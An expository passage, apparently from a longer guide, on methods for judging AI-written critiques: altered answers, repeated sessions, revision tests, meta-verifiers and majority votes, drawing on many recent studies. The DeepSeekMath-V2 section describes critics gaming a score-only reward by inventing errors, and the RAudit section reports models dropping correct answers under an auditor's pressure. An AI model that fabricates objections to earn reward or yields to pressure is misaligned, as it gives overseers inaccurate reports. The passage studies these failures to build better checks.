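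The judge can also ask several fresh copies of the model for a complete critique and see which objections recur. Recurrence shows that an objection isn't a random slip, but it is weaker evidence that the objection is true, because copies of a model share its misconceptions. *TRACE* (2026), which sets out rules for auditing the conclusions of AI agents, treats agreement as uninformative if the parties start from identical assumptions.

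An objection that doesn't recur may still be sound. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had a model review 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Three rounds of fresh sessions found 56, 37 and 29 of the errors. On average, two sessions on the same text both found only 52% of the errors that either found. A judge who kept only the recurring objections would have discarded many sound ones.

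But 52% is also far more than chance would produce. If each session had caught a random 27% of the errors, which was the average, two sessions would have shared less than 20%. The copies tended to miss the same errors, so five copies that find no error are much weaker evidence for an answer than five independent reviewers who find none.

Song's results also favour a review in a fresh session over a second review in the same conversation. In the conversation that had produced the text, the first review scored an F1 of 27.1% and the second scored 21.7%, while a review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. These scores are less reliable because Song could not check the records of these same-model reviews against the models' raw output, and because an automatic matcher that nobody audited by hand decided which errors each review had found.

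### Three altered answers

Altering the answer tests whether the objection depends on the flaw it names. The judge prepares three more texts and gives each to fresh copies of the critic, which don't know that anything has changed:

- A repaired answer, in which the judge corrects only the alleged flaw. For the reading trial, it calculates the margin from the twenty school averages. The objection should vanish.
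- A known-correct answer of the same form, such as a report on a trial that assigned each pupil to a reading app separately, with statistics that an expert has approved. The objection should not appear.
- A reworded answer, with the same facts and the same flaw. The objection should stay.

The numbers below are invented. They give the number of sessions, out of 20, in which each of four critics raised the objection about pupils at the same school.

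| Critic | Original | Repaired | Known-correct | Reworded | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 1 | 1 | 17 | The objection depends on how the answer calculates the margin |
| Q | 18 | 17 | 18 | 18 | The critic makes this complaint about any trial with pupils |
| R | 18 | 2 | 1 | 5 | The critic reacts to particular words in the original |
| S | 18 | 2 | 16 | 17 | The critic looks for a mention of school averages, whether or not the trial needs them |

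Critic Q may still be right about the original answer, but it would have raised the same objection whether or not the answer was flawed, so the objection is not evidence of a flaw. To test critic S, the judge can try a sham repair that mentions school averages but leaves the calculation unchanged. If S drops its objection then too, it was reacting to the mention of school averages and not to the calculation.

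Even critic P's pattern doesn't prove that the objection is true. A critic that wrongly believes 7 divides 1601 will object to answer B because of n = 39. It will stop objecting if the judge shortens the range to 0 to 38, and it will accept the correct claim that n² + n + 17 is prime for n = 0 to 15. If the judge rewords answer B, it will object again. The critic passes all three tests with a false objection because they show what it responds to without checking whether its belief is right.

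Known-correct answers are the easiest of the three to collect, and they can expose a poor critic quickly. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a test with 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B called 47% of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. With so few queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant, and a model with no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly one in five. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) reports that weaker models using software tools also often mistake a correct step for an error.

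### Making the alterations properly

A careless edit invalidates the test. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) runs a similar test in reverse, damaging the reasoning of sound papers and comparing the result with edits that keep the meaning. Human annotators checked whether the damaging edits were plausible, minimal, and affected the paper's soundness. A judge should check repairs the same way.

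A repair can also introduce a new error or leave an old one. Suppose the judge responds to "n = 40 gives 41²" by changing answer A to "every n from 0 upward except 40". The critic may now object that n = 41 gives 41 × 43. It has correctly dropped its original objection, and the new one is also sound. A judge who checks only whether the critic still objects would wrongly conclude that the critic objects to every answer.

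The judge therefore needs a rule for deciding whether two objections are the same. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can find flaws inserted into research designs, requires a match on three points: the element of the design, its faulty state, and the reason why that state is a flaw. In the reading trial, the element is the margin of error, the faulty state is that it was calculated from single pupils, and the reason is that pupils at the same school are similar, which makes the margin too small. A complaint that the margin is too large would not match. *Tampered ML* also does not count a critique whose recommended fix would recreate the flaw.

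Sometimes a critic notices an alteration but misdescribes it. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) altered papers so that their methods were no longer properly explained. The model reviewing them sometimes marked down the presentation instead of the soundness. It was right to lower a score, but a complaint about presentation would not refute a paper's claims.

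### When questioning becomes pressure

Repeated questions can make a critic drop a sound objection. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) measured this risk for answers. An auditor model that didn't know the correct answers checked only whether each model's reasoning supported its conclusion, and the model then answered again. On 1,000 questions about cause and effect, the strictest audit made five models abandon 21% to 32% of their correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy still rose by almost 10 percentage points because it corrected more answers than it spoiled, while GPT-4o's fell by about 2. These rates are rough because they depend on the grader. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the grader of identical responses, the share of correct answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to abandon rose from 17% to 33%.

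The wording of a question can also introduce an error. In one exchange, Claude had correctly calculated an excess of $9,500. A polite auditor said the user's hint of $11,403 suggested a missing setup fee, and Claude added one to reach that number. Chang and Geng blame the accommodating tone, but the auditor had also supplied the false number and a fee to justify it. A judge should ask what the critic's figure is based on without suggesting another.

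The auditor's narrow check is still useful for critics because their working sometimes contradicts their objections. In one case, Llama 3.3 worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 because the user had suggested it. It returned to 45 after the auditor pointed out the mismatch. On 500 arithmetic problems with false hints, its accuracy rose from 90% to 97%, though part of that gain may come from the second attempt or from the instruction to put hints aside. The check can't help when the working and the conclusion agree and are both wrong, and Chang and Geng found 51 questions about cause and effect that no version of the audit corrected.

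To separate the effect of pressure from that of evidence, the judge needs a neutral comparison. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, compares a challenge ("Are you sure about that? I think it might be different") with a plain request for the final answer. It also tests asserting a false answer to a model that was right and the true answer to one that was wrong. *Who Flips?* (2026) has a model write an argument for a wrong option in a separate session, then shows it to a model that had answered correctly. A judge can adapt these designs by challenging a critic on objections already known to be sound or unsound. If the critic withdraws both kinds equally often, its withdrawals don't indicate whether an objection is sound. In any case, a critic that withdraws without giving a new reason has not shown its objection to be false, and the judge should go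 by the reasons already on record.

### Signs of error inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of error in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of four open models and let the models continue. In one case the reasoning carried the error through to a total of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 silently recovered like this on 55 to 78% of school-level problems and 41 to 59% of harder ones. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the error openly.

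Phan and colleagues then compared runs that had silently recovered with clean runs on the same questions. Both kinds ended in correct answers, yet a simple classifier could tell their activations apart almost perfectly. The average difference gives a direction that the researchers call the *critique vector*:

v = average over questions of (h with the inserted error − h without it),

where h is the average activation over the final answer at one layer of the model. Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model works makes it more inclined to find fault. With this change, models located about 5% more of the errors in a collection of faulty mathematical solutions. In one example, a model that had approved 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 now noticed that the sum is 29. But the change sometimes also made Qwen3-4B treat correct steps as errors, so v partly reflects a readiness to object.

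The silent recovery almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues found it in no more than 1.9% of all problems. That figure understates the recovery rate because most of those runs contained no mistake, but even among runs with faulty reasoning, at most about 11% ended in a correct answer. A likely reason is that a model that can add 3 and 4 correctly can also detect an inserted error in that sum, while its own mistakes often come from information it lacks.

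An internal sign of error can't show that a written objection is correct. The classifier uses an average over the whole final answer, so it doesn't identify the faulty step or a target claim. Phan and colleagues also trained it on models finishing their own reasoning, not on critics reading someone else's answer. Even an accurate sign that answer A is wrong would not make a false reason such as "n = 20 gives 17 × 27" true.

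## Correcting the answer as the critique advises

A judge can also test a critique by having a *solver* revise the answer as the critique advises, then checking whether the new version is better. The solver may be the model that wrote the answer or another one. This test requires a way to score both versions, such as a known answer or a set of tests for a program, so it is more useful for comparing critics on questions with known answers than for settling a single disputed objection.

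### Scoring a critique by its correction

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, built a benchmark on this idea in January 2025. A model receives a question and a solution, checks the solution step by step until it finds an error, and then writes a corrected solution from that step on. Its score is

performance = E[I(y)],

where y is the corrected solution, I(y) is 1 if the final answer in y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over all the questions. The critique doesn't appear in the formula and affects the score only through the correction.

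In one example, Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, Shawn takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The solution counts only the lawns each could finish alone, 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. The critique is that they are working together, so part-finished lawns count too. The correction adds their rates, 1/48 + 1/48 + 1/24 = 1/12 of a lawn per minute, which gives 10 lawns in two hours.

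Some earlier benchmarks scored a critique only by whether its verdict on the solution was right. Tang and colleagues had graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for one of these benchmarks. The verdict was right 81% of the time, but in almost a third of those cases the analysis either missed the real error in a wrong solution or reported an error in a correct one.

RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to questions in mathematics and science. About half are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. Six models from 2024 averaged between 55% (GPT-4o) and 66% (o1-mini, an early reasoning model). They scored highest on school arithmetic, at 85 to 94%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%, so they made more correct solutions wrong than they fixed. When the models criticised their own solutions, only o1-mini improved, from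 59% to 63%, and the others lost 2 to 5 points.

These scores reflect problem-solving as well as criticism, because the same model writes both the critique and the correction and may solve the problem again. Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the solution they were given. GPT-4o, for example, got 59% of the questions right when it answered them directly. Tang and colleagues checked for this shortcut by hand and found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the required format. But a model can follow the format and still get its correction by solving the problem again.

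### What happens to rejected answers

Later experiments give the two jobs to different models. Tanveer had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged all 100 solutions: Gemini itself, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the critique and revised the solution once.

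Each rejection has one of four outcomes. A *repair* turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *damage* does the reverse. A *miscorrection* replaces a wrong answer with a different wrong answer. *No change* means the solver returns the same answer.

| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rejected, of 48** | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Repair | 9 | 12 | 0 |
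| Miscorrection | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| **Correct answers rejected, of 52** | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, but its accuracy gain from 52% to 58% is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Using gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy to 64%, which is a significant gain (p = 0.0005). The difference between 58% and 64% is not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b leads to higher accuracy than self-review. However, gpt-oss-20b's rejections were much better targeted, with 2.3 for each repair compared with 6.6 for self-review.

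A reviewer can be poor even if it spoils few correct answers, because the model may ignore its critiques. Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, but Gemini changed only three of them. In one of the three, the correct answer was 17. The reviewer objected that 17 sets of three points would not always give 17 distinct circles, and Gemini changed its answer to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18 correct answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% it reached with no review.

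Tanveer calls this resistance "revision inertia". But Gemini kept 15 of the 18 correct answers and only 9 of the 41 wrong ones. A general tendency to keep answers would not explain that difference. Gemini may have worked through each problem again and been more likely to reach the same number when that number was right.

The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A rate limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so the model might catch more than 56% of errors under better conditions. More seriously, Gemini never revised an answer without a critique, so the experiment can't show how many of the repairs a second attempt alone would have produced.

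### Improvements that the critique did not cause

Suppose a critic objects to answer A by falsely claiming that n = 20 gives 17 × 27. A careful solver might recheck the formula, find that it actually fails at n = 40, and correct the range. The false objection would then get credit for an improvement that came from the solver's own check.

As a control, the same solver can revise the same answer without a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports such a comparison on 2,000 answers with planted faults. A large model fixed the fault 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed it 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without it. The feedback added about 9 points for the large model and 35 for the small one. On 1,000 more natural examples, it added 19 points for the large model and 27 for the small one.

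A single revision can also succeed or fail by luck, so it helps to make several. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. During training, they scored each critique c by its average effect on three revisions:

H(c) = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3 − r₀,

where r₀ is the draft's score in automatic browser tests and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the scores of the revisions. This formula still credits the critique with anything the solver would have fixed anyway. To remove that credit, a judge can replace r₀ with the average score of several revisions made without a critique.

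Meng and colleagues also trained a separate model to revise without critiques. On one benchmark, its final pages scored 40.0, compared with 41.5 for the model trained with critiques. On another, the two models scored 26.7% and 38.9%. Meng and colleagues conclude that critiques add value beyond a second pass. But most of the gap on the second benchmark was already there in the first drafts, which scored 22.6% and 34.2%. Revising added 4.1 points without critiques and 4.7 with them. On the first benchmark, revising added 4.4 points without critiques and only 2.4 with them. Training a model to criticise may well make it write better drafts, but these results are weak evidence that a critique improves a particular draft.

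Even a poor critique may help by alerting the solver that something is wrong. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested critiques from the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B on five tasks. Revisions with these critiques scored about 4 to 11 points higher on average than revisions without any. In one example, a schedule gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75 and put part of Nancy's meeting outside her free hours. The tiny model's critique identified only the first problem, while a critique from a model about fifty times larger identified both. But a capable solver may fix both problems even if the critique mentions only one, because it may rework the whole schedule. On this scheduling task, changing the critic's size moved the success rate by at most 9 points, while changing the solver's size moved it by up to 32.

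To test whether a critique's content matters, the judge can give the solver a critique of similar length and tone written for another answer. If the answer improves as much as it does with the original critique, the solver needed only a warning that something might be wrong.

A critique may also supply the solution. "14 is wrong, it should be 12" lets the solver copy the 12 without learning what was wrong with 14, so the test measures how well the critic solves problems. The judge can delete the 12 from the critique and see whether the solver can correct the answer from the objection alone. The judge can also give the solver the 12 without the objection. If that works equally well, the objection added nothing to the correction.

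### Sound critiques and failed repairs

A revised answer can still be wrong after a sound critique, because the solver may not know how to fix the error. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied debates between models and models reviewing their own work, in 14 combinations of model, question set and method. It counted a "detection" whenever a model changed its answer, and 53 to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. No reviewer had to identify an error, and a change could come from a fresh calculation or even a difference in formatting. Tanveer cites the paper as finding that revisions are wrong 53 to 94% of the time when a model flags an error, but the range doesn't measure how often revisions fail after a sound critique.

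It also combines miscorrection, which leaves accuracy unchanged, with damage, which lowers it. Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a correct answer, but this is hard to reconcile with some of their results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. Those repairs alone should have raised its accuracy by about 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 2, so many correct answers must have become wrong or unreadable.

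A judge who suspects that the solver is at fault can give the same critique to a stronger solver. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on writing tasks. Larger solvers followed the same critiques more closely and improved the text more. When the solver stayed the same, larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but these led to little extra improvement on average. A critique can therefore help one solver but not another, even though its truth doesn't depend on the solver.

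Kim and colleagues then scored critiques by having a model assess whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the solver acted on it, and whether the aspect it criticised improved. This method gives critiques less credit for unrelated improvements. But whether the critique named a real weakness is what the judge had to determine in the first place, and the score is only as reliable as the model assessing it.

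Rewarding a critic only for improvement in the answer also seems to train it poorly. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, a critic trained this way led to final scores of 38.0% and 34.6% on the two benchmarks. Rewarding correct diagnosis first, and then both diagnosis and improvement, led to 41.5% and 38.9%.

### Sound critiques that the solver ignores

Sometimes the solver doesn't attempt the repair. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist feedback. Researchers ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but the cause remains unknown.

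In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often critiques went unused on 4,181 olympiad problems. They compared two designs built on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The first was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, a solver answered it, and a reviewer sent advice that the solver could ignore. The second was a group of three models that discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

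| | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 34% | 94% |
| Rate of repair guided by the reviewer | 5% | 29% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 89% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise than the group's, but its useful critiques rarely changed the answer. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, and the pipeline submitted the old one. Someone who judged the two reviewers only by repairs would have preferred the group's, which was less precise. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B. The pipeline's warnings were right 88% of the time and the group's 72%, but only 9% of the pipeline's useful critiques led to a changed answer, compared with 74% of the group's.

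The two designs differ in more than how critiques reach the solver, so comparing them doesn't isolate one cause. Yang, Jiang and colleagues therefore also varied the pipeline itself. When they required the solver to acknowledge each critique, the share of useful critiques followed by a changed answer fell from 34% to 18%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could meet the requirement by acknowledging a critique and keeping its answer. When they placed the advice directly in the solver's working text, only 23% of useful critiques were followed by a changed answer, yet accuracy rose to 86.3%, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with greater use of critiques.

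By ignoring critiques, the pipeline also kept more correct answers after false alarms, much as Gemini did in Tanveer's experiment. A developer should therefore measure how often the solver acts on sound critiques separately from how often it acts on unsound ones, because making it follow critiques more readily would raise both rates.

To assess a single critique, the judge should compare the disputed passage before and after the revision. If the solver left that passage alone and fixed something else, the improvement is not evidence for the objection. If the solver changed nothing, the objection hasn't been tested and remains unresolved.

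## Having a second model review the critique

A judge with thousands of critiques can't look for a witness, question the critic or request a revision for each one. The judge can instead give each critique to a *meta-verifier*, a model that decides whether the problems the critique names exist and whether they justify its verdict. This helps only if the meta-verifier is usually right and doesn't make the same mistakes as the critic.

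### A correct score with invented errors

Developers needed meta-verifiers because the way they trained critics had a loophole. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to grade mathematical proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap scored 0.

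The critic had to describe any issues in a proof and then predict the score. If s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the critic's, the critic's reward was R_format × R_score. R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Suppose a proof of answer B relies on the statement that every odd number below 1681 is prime, and a mathematician gives the proof a score of 0. One critic objects that 9 is odd and not prime, while another falsely objects that n = 39 gives a multiple of 7. If both critics predict a score of 0, both get the full reward, because the reward depends only on the scores. A critic can therefore learn to recognise the kind of proof that usually fails and invent an error to go with the low score.

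### Rewarding the critic for its reasons

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole in four steps:

1. They trained a first critic on scores alone.
2. Mathematicians read its critiques and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality.
3. They trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, lists the faults in the critique, and grades it.
4. They trained the critic with the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta, as an extra factor in the reward:

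R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The meta-verifier's instructions cover much of what a judge has to check. The meta-verifier must go back to the proof and confirm that it does what the critique claims. It must then decide whether each alleged defect exists and whether the critique analyses it accurately. The critique gets 0 if all the alleged defects are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly expressed or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit the defects.

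The table applies these rules to the flawed proof of answer B, whose correct score is 0. It assumes that the layout is right and that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the false statement about odd numbers, predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifies it but adds an invented error, predicts 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives only an invented error, predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
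| Gives only a real but minor slip, predicts 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong, predicts 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the critique gets full marks from the meta-verifier even though it misses a fatal error. Under the instructions, a critique that reports no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones. During training, R_score penalises such a critique because the mathematician's score is available. A judge who uses the meta-verifier alone doesn't have that score, so a critic that never reports errors would get full marks.

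*ScalePRM* (2025) broadens the prompt so that the reviewer also looks for errors the critic missed. The critic no longer benefits from leaving errors out, but the reviewer has to search the whole answer again. Shao and colleagues consider reviewing easier than criticising because the reviewer only has to check the issues it is given.

Shao and colleagues grade proofs rather than the truth of the theorems, so a judge who wants to know whether a conclusion is false still has to check whether each defect the second model confirms affects that conclusion.

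With the new reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so the critic may have learned to describe real errors, or it may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier scores highly. If mathematicians had graded a sample of the critiques, their grades would have separated these explanations.

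The average also includes critiques that reported no errors, which normally get full marks. If half of the critiques reported no errors, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. The original problem may therefore have been worse than it appears from the 0.85 average.

The evidence that the finished system can find errors is better. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to the experts who graded its proofs. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. But Shao and colleagues did not run the same system without meta-verification, so these results don't show how much that step contributed.

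### How often the reasons match the experts'

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons in critiques with reasons written by people. Its VerifierBench section contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. They read past the first mistake because it is often not the fatal one.

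One of these proofs tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, which is true. It concludes this from the fact that only a circle satisfies a condition that any shortest curve must satisfy. This is a fatal error, because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step confuses two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. A critic who objects only to the signs has found a real mistake but not the reason the proof fails.

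GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. Its score fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. Across all the models, this requirement lowered scores on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

The 55.1% is an average mark, not the share of invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons. A rejection earns 1 if it identifies every relevant error, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false complaints, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections earned about 0.75 on average (55.1/73.3). They could all have earned 0.75, or half could have earned 1 and the other half 0.5. Whatever the mix, at most about half matched the experts' reasons completely.

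VerifierBench is also harder than a random collection of proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones that a smaller model had judged inconsistently across repeated checks.

GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 78.9% of the valid proofs. Kong and colleagues analyzed 95 valid proofs that it had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error. Many of these objections are presumably true but immaterial. The benchmark counts a proof as fully correct only if it has no recoverable errors, so some of these cases depend on whether a flaw is a small error or a matter of style.

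Skill at writing proofs also doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote the best proofs of the 11 models but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it reviewed. Better provers tended to catch more invalid proofs, however. A developer should therefore test a candidate reviewer on both sound and unsound critiques before choosing it for its problem-solving ability.

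### Reviewing with the answer in hand

Kong and colleagues used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to compare the models' reasons with the experts', and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. They gave it the expert's analysis of each proof and instructed it to treat that analysis as the truth and not to grade the proof again. It only had to decide whether two texts described the same error in the same step, so the result doesn't show that a fairly small model can review critiques this reliably without an expert's analysis.

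The same model did far worse when it had to find the errors itself, rejecting only 38.7% of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench. Reviewing a given objection is probably easier than searching a whole proof, so its accuracy as an unaided meta-verifier may lie somewhere between that figure and 96.7%.

An expert analysis is useful for scoring critics on a benchmark, but a judge who already has one for a particular answer hardly needs a meta-verifier. The analysis can also mislead the reviewer if the expert overlooked something. Under VerifierBench's rules, an objection to a step the experts did not mark as wrong generally counts as a false alarm, even if the objection is sound.

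Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CRITICEVAL* that models' grades of critiques matched people's more closely when the models could see a reference critique. The correlation between GPT-4-turbo's grades and human grades was 0.66 with a reference and 0.47 without one, while the average for people was 0.79. The correlation was also lower without a reference for the three other models in this comparison, although GPT-3.5-turbo's was low either way. The references were GPT-4 drafts that people had corrected, so they may have suited GPT-4-turbo better than references written from scratch.

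These models are obsolete, but newer reviewers also have to judge critiques and answers from newer models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that judged answers without a reference. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. That model judged answers, not critiques, but a meta-verifier may well have the same difficulty when its critic improves. A test on old critiques would then overstate the meta-verifier's accuracy.

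### Labelling proofs without experts

Shao and colleagues needed more labelled proofs as their system improved, and the errors were becoming too subtle for people to label quickly. They therefore automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier reviews each critique that reports a problem m times. The critique counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it.
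3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1. In any other case, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, k is 2, each critique has a 30% chance of finding a proof's fatal error, and the reviews are always right. If the critiques are independent, at least two of them will find the error 74% of the time, and the proof will correctly get 0. Exactly one will find it 20% of the time, so the proof will go to an expert or be discarded. All eight will miss it 6% of the time (0.7⁸), and the flawed proof will get 1.

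Under this rule, an error the critic invents can lower a proof's score only if several reviews confirm it. There is no similar check on errors the critic misses, because a proof gets 1 whenever no problem has been confirmed. If the critic can't recognize a certain kind of error, more critiques won't help, and the next critic will train on the flawed proof as an example of a correct one.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts but give no figure. A figure for proofs labelled 1 would be useful, because the rule offers the least protection there.

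### What a majority vote adds

The m reviews help for the same reason that a jury can be more reliable than one juror. Suppose that five reviewers each judge an objection correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94.

The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 20% to 6%.

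Now suppose the five reviewers are each still right 80% of the time but all make the same mistakes. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, so the other four reviews add nothing to the first.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. If one objection in ten fools all five, and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 89% of the time. Adding more reviewers can't raise this above 90%, because the same objections would fool them too.

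Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges carried only about two effective votes between them. In other words, their combined verdict was worth about as much as that of two independent judges. For votes that are all equally correlated, a standard formula gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between any two of them. If this formula applies here, r is about 0.44. These were nine different models, and repeated reviews from a single model may overlap even more. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues also trained the final critic to act as a meta-verifier, so an error that the model misunderstands could mislead it in both roles.

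Reviewers that work in different ways are more useful than extra copies of the same reviewer. One could check the objection from scratch, without seeing the critic's argument for it, while another runs a calculation. If a concrete example would prove the objection, such as an input on which the answer fails, checking that example once is more conclusive than any number of reviewers' votes.

### Accepting an answer only if every check is clean

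A developer who especially fears wrong answers can demand unanimity and accept an answer only if several separate critiques all find nothing wrong. This catches an error even if only one critique notices it. However, false alarms also add up, as they do in a long list of weak objections. If eight independent critiques each object to 5% of correct proofs, the share of correct proofs rejected is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%.

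Unanimity had a much smaller downside when Kong and colleagues used eight checks in the system that grades proofs for their benchmark. On 94 proofs kept out of the system's training, it raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

If the checks had been independent and each had accepted any valid proof with a probability of 81.4%, all eight would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸), and almost no invalid proof would have passed. The small changes suggest that the checks mostly objected to the same valid proofs and missed the same invalid ones. Requiring unanimity therefore rejects fewer correct answers than if the checks were independent, but it also catches fewer wrong ones. With only 94 proofs, a change of two percentage points corresponds to about one proof, so the exact effect is uncertain.

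Reviewing objections before counting them can reduce the drawbacks of requiring unanimity. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that does this for the IMO problems. A model drafts a solution and improves it, and a critic then writes a "bug report" that divides the issues into critical errors and gaps in justification. An optional review deletes any issue found not to be real. The model revises the solution to address the remaining issues, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes five checks.

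In the earlier example, eight critiques each object to 5% of correct proofs. If a reviewer deletes 80% of these false alarms, each critique objects to only 1% of correct proofs, and the share rejected after eight critiques falls from 34% to about 8%. But a reviewer that is right 80% of the time will also delete one in five real objections, and a deleted objection may be the only one that identified the error. It seems safer for the reviewer to mark objections as upheld or unresolved than to delete the doubtful ones.

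Requiring unanimity also does less harm in a pipeline that can revise its work. A false alarm there usually leads to another round of revision, whereas a judge giving a final verdict would reject a correct solution. Huang and Yang tell the model to revise a passage even when it disagrees with an objection, so that the next reader is less likely to misunderstand it.

The pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Without it, these models scored 21% to 38%, even when each picked the best of 32 attempts. The result supports the procedure of repeated checking and revision as a whole, but Huang and Yang did not measure the effect of reviewing the bug reports.

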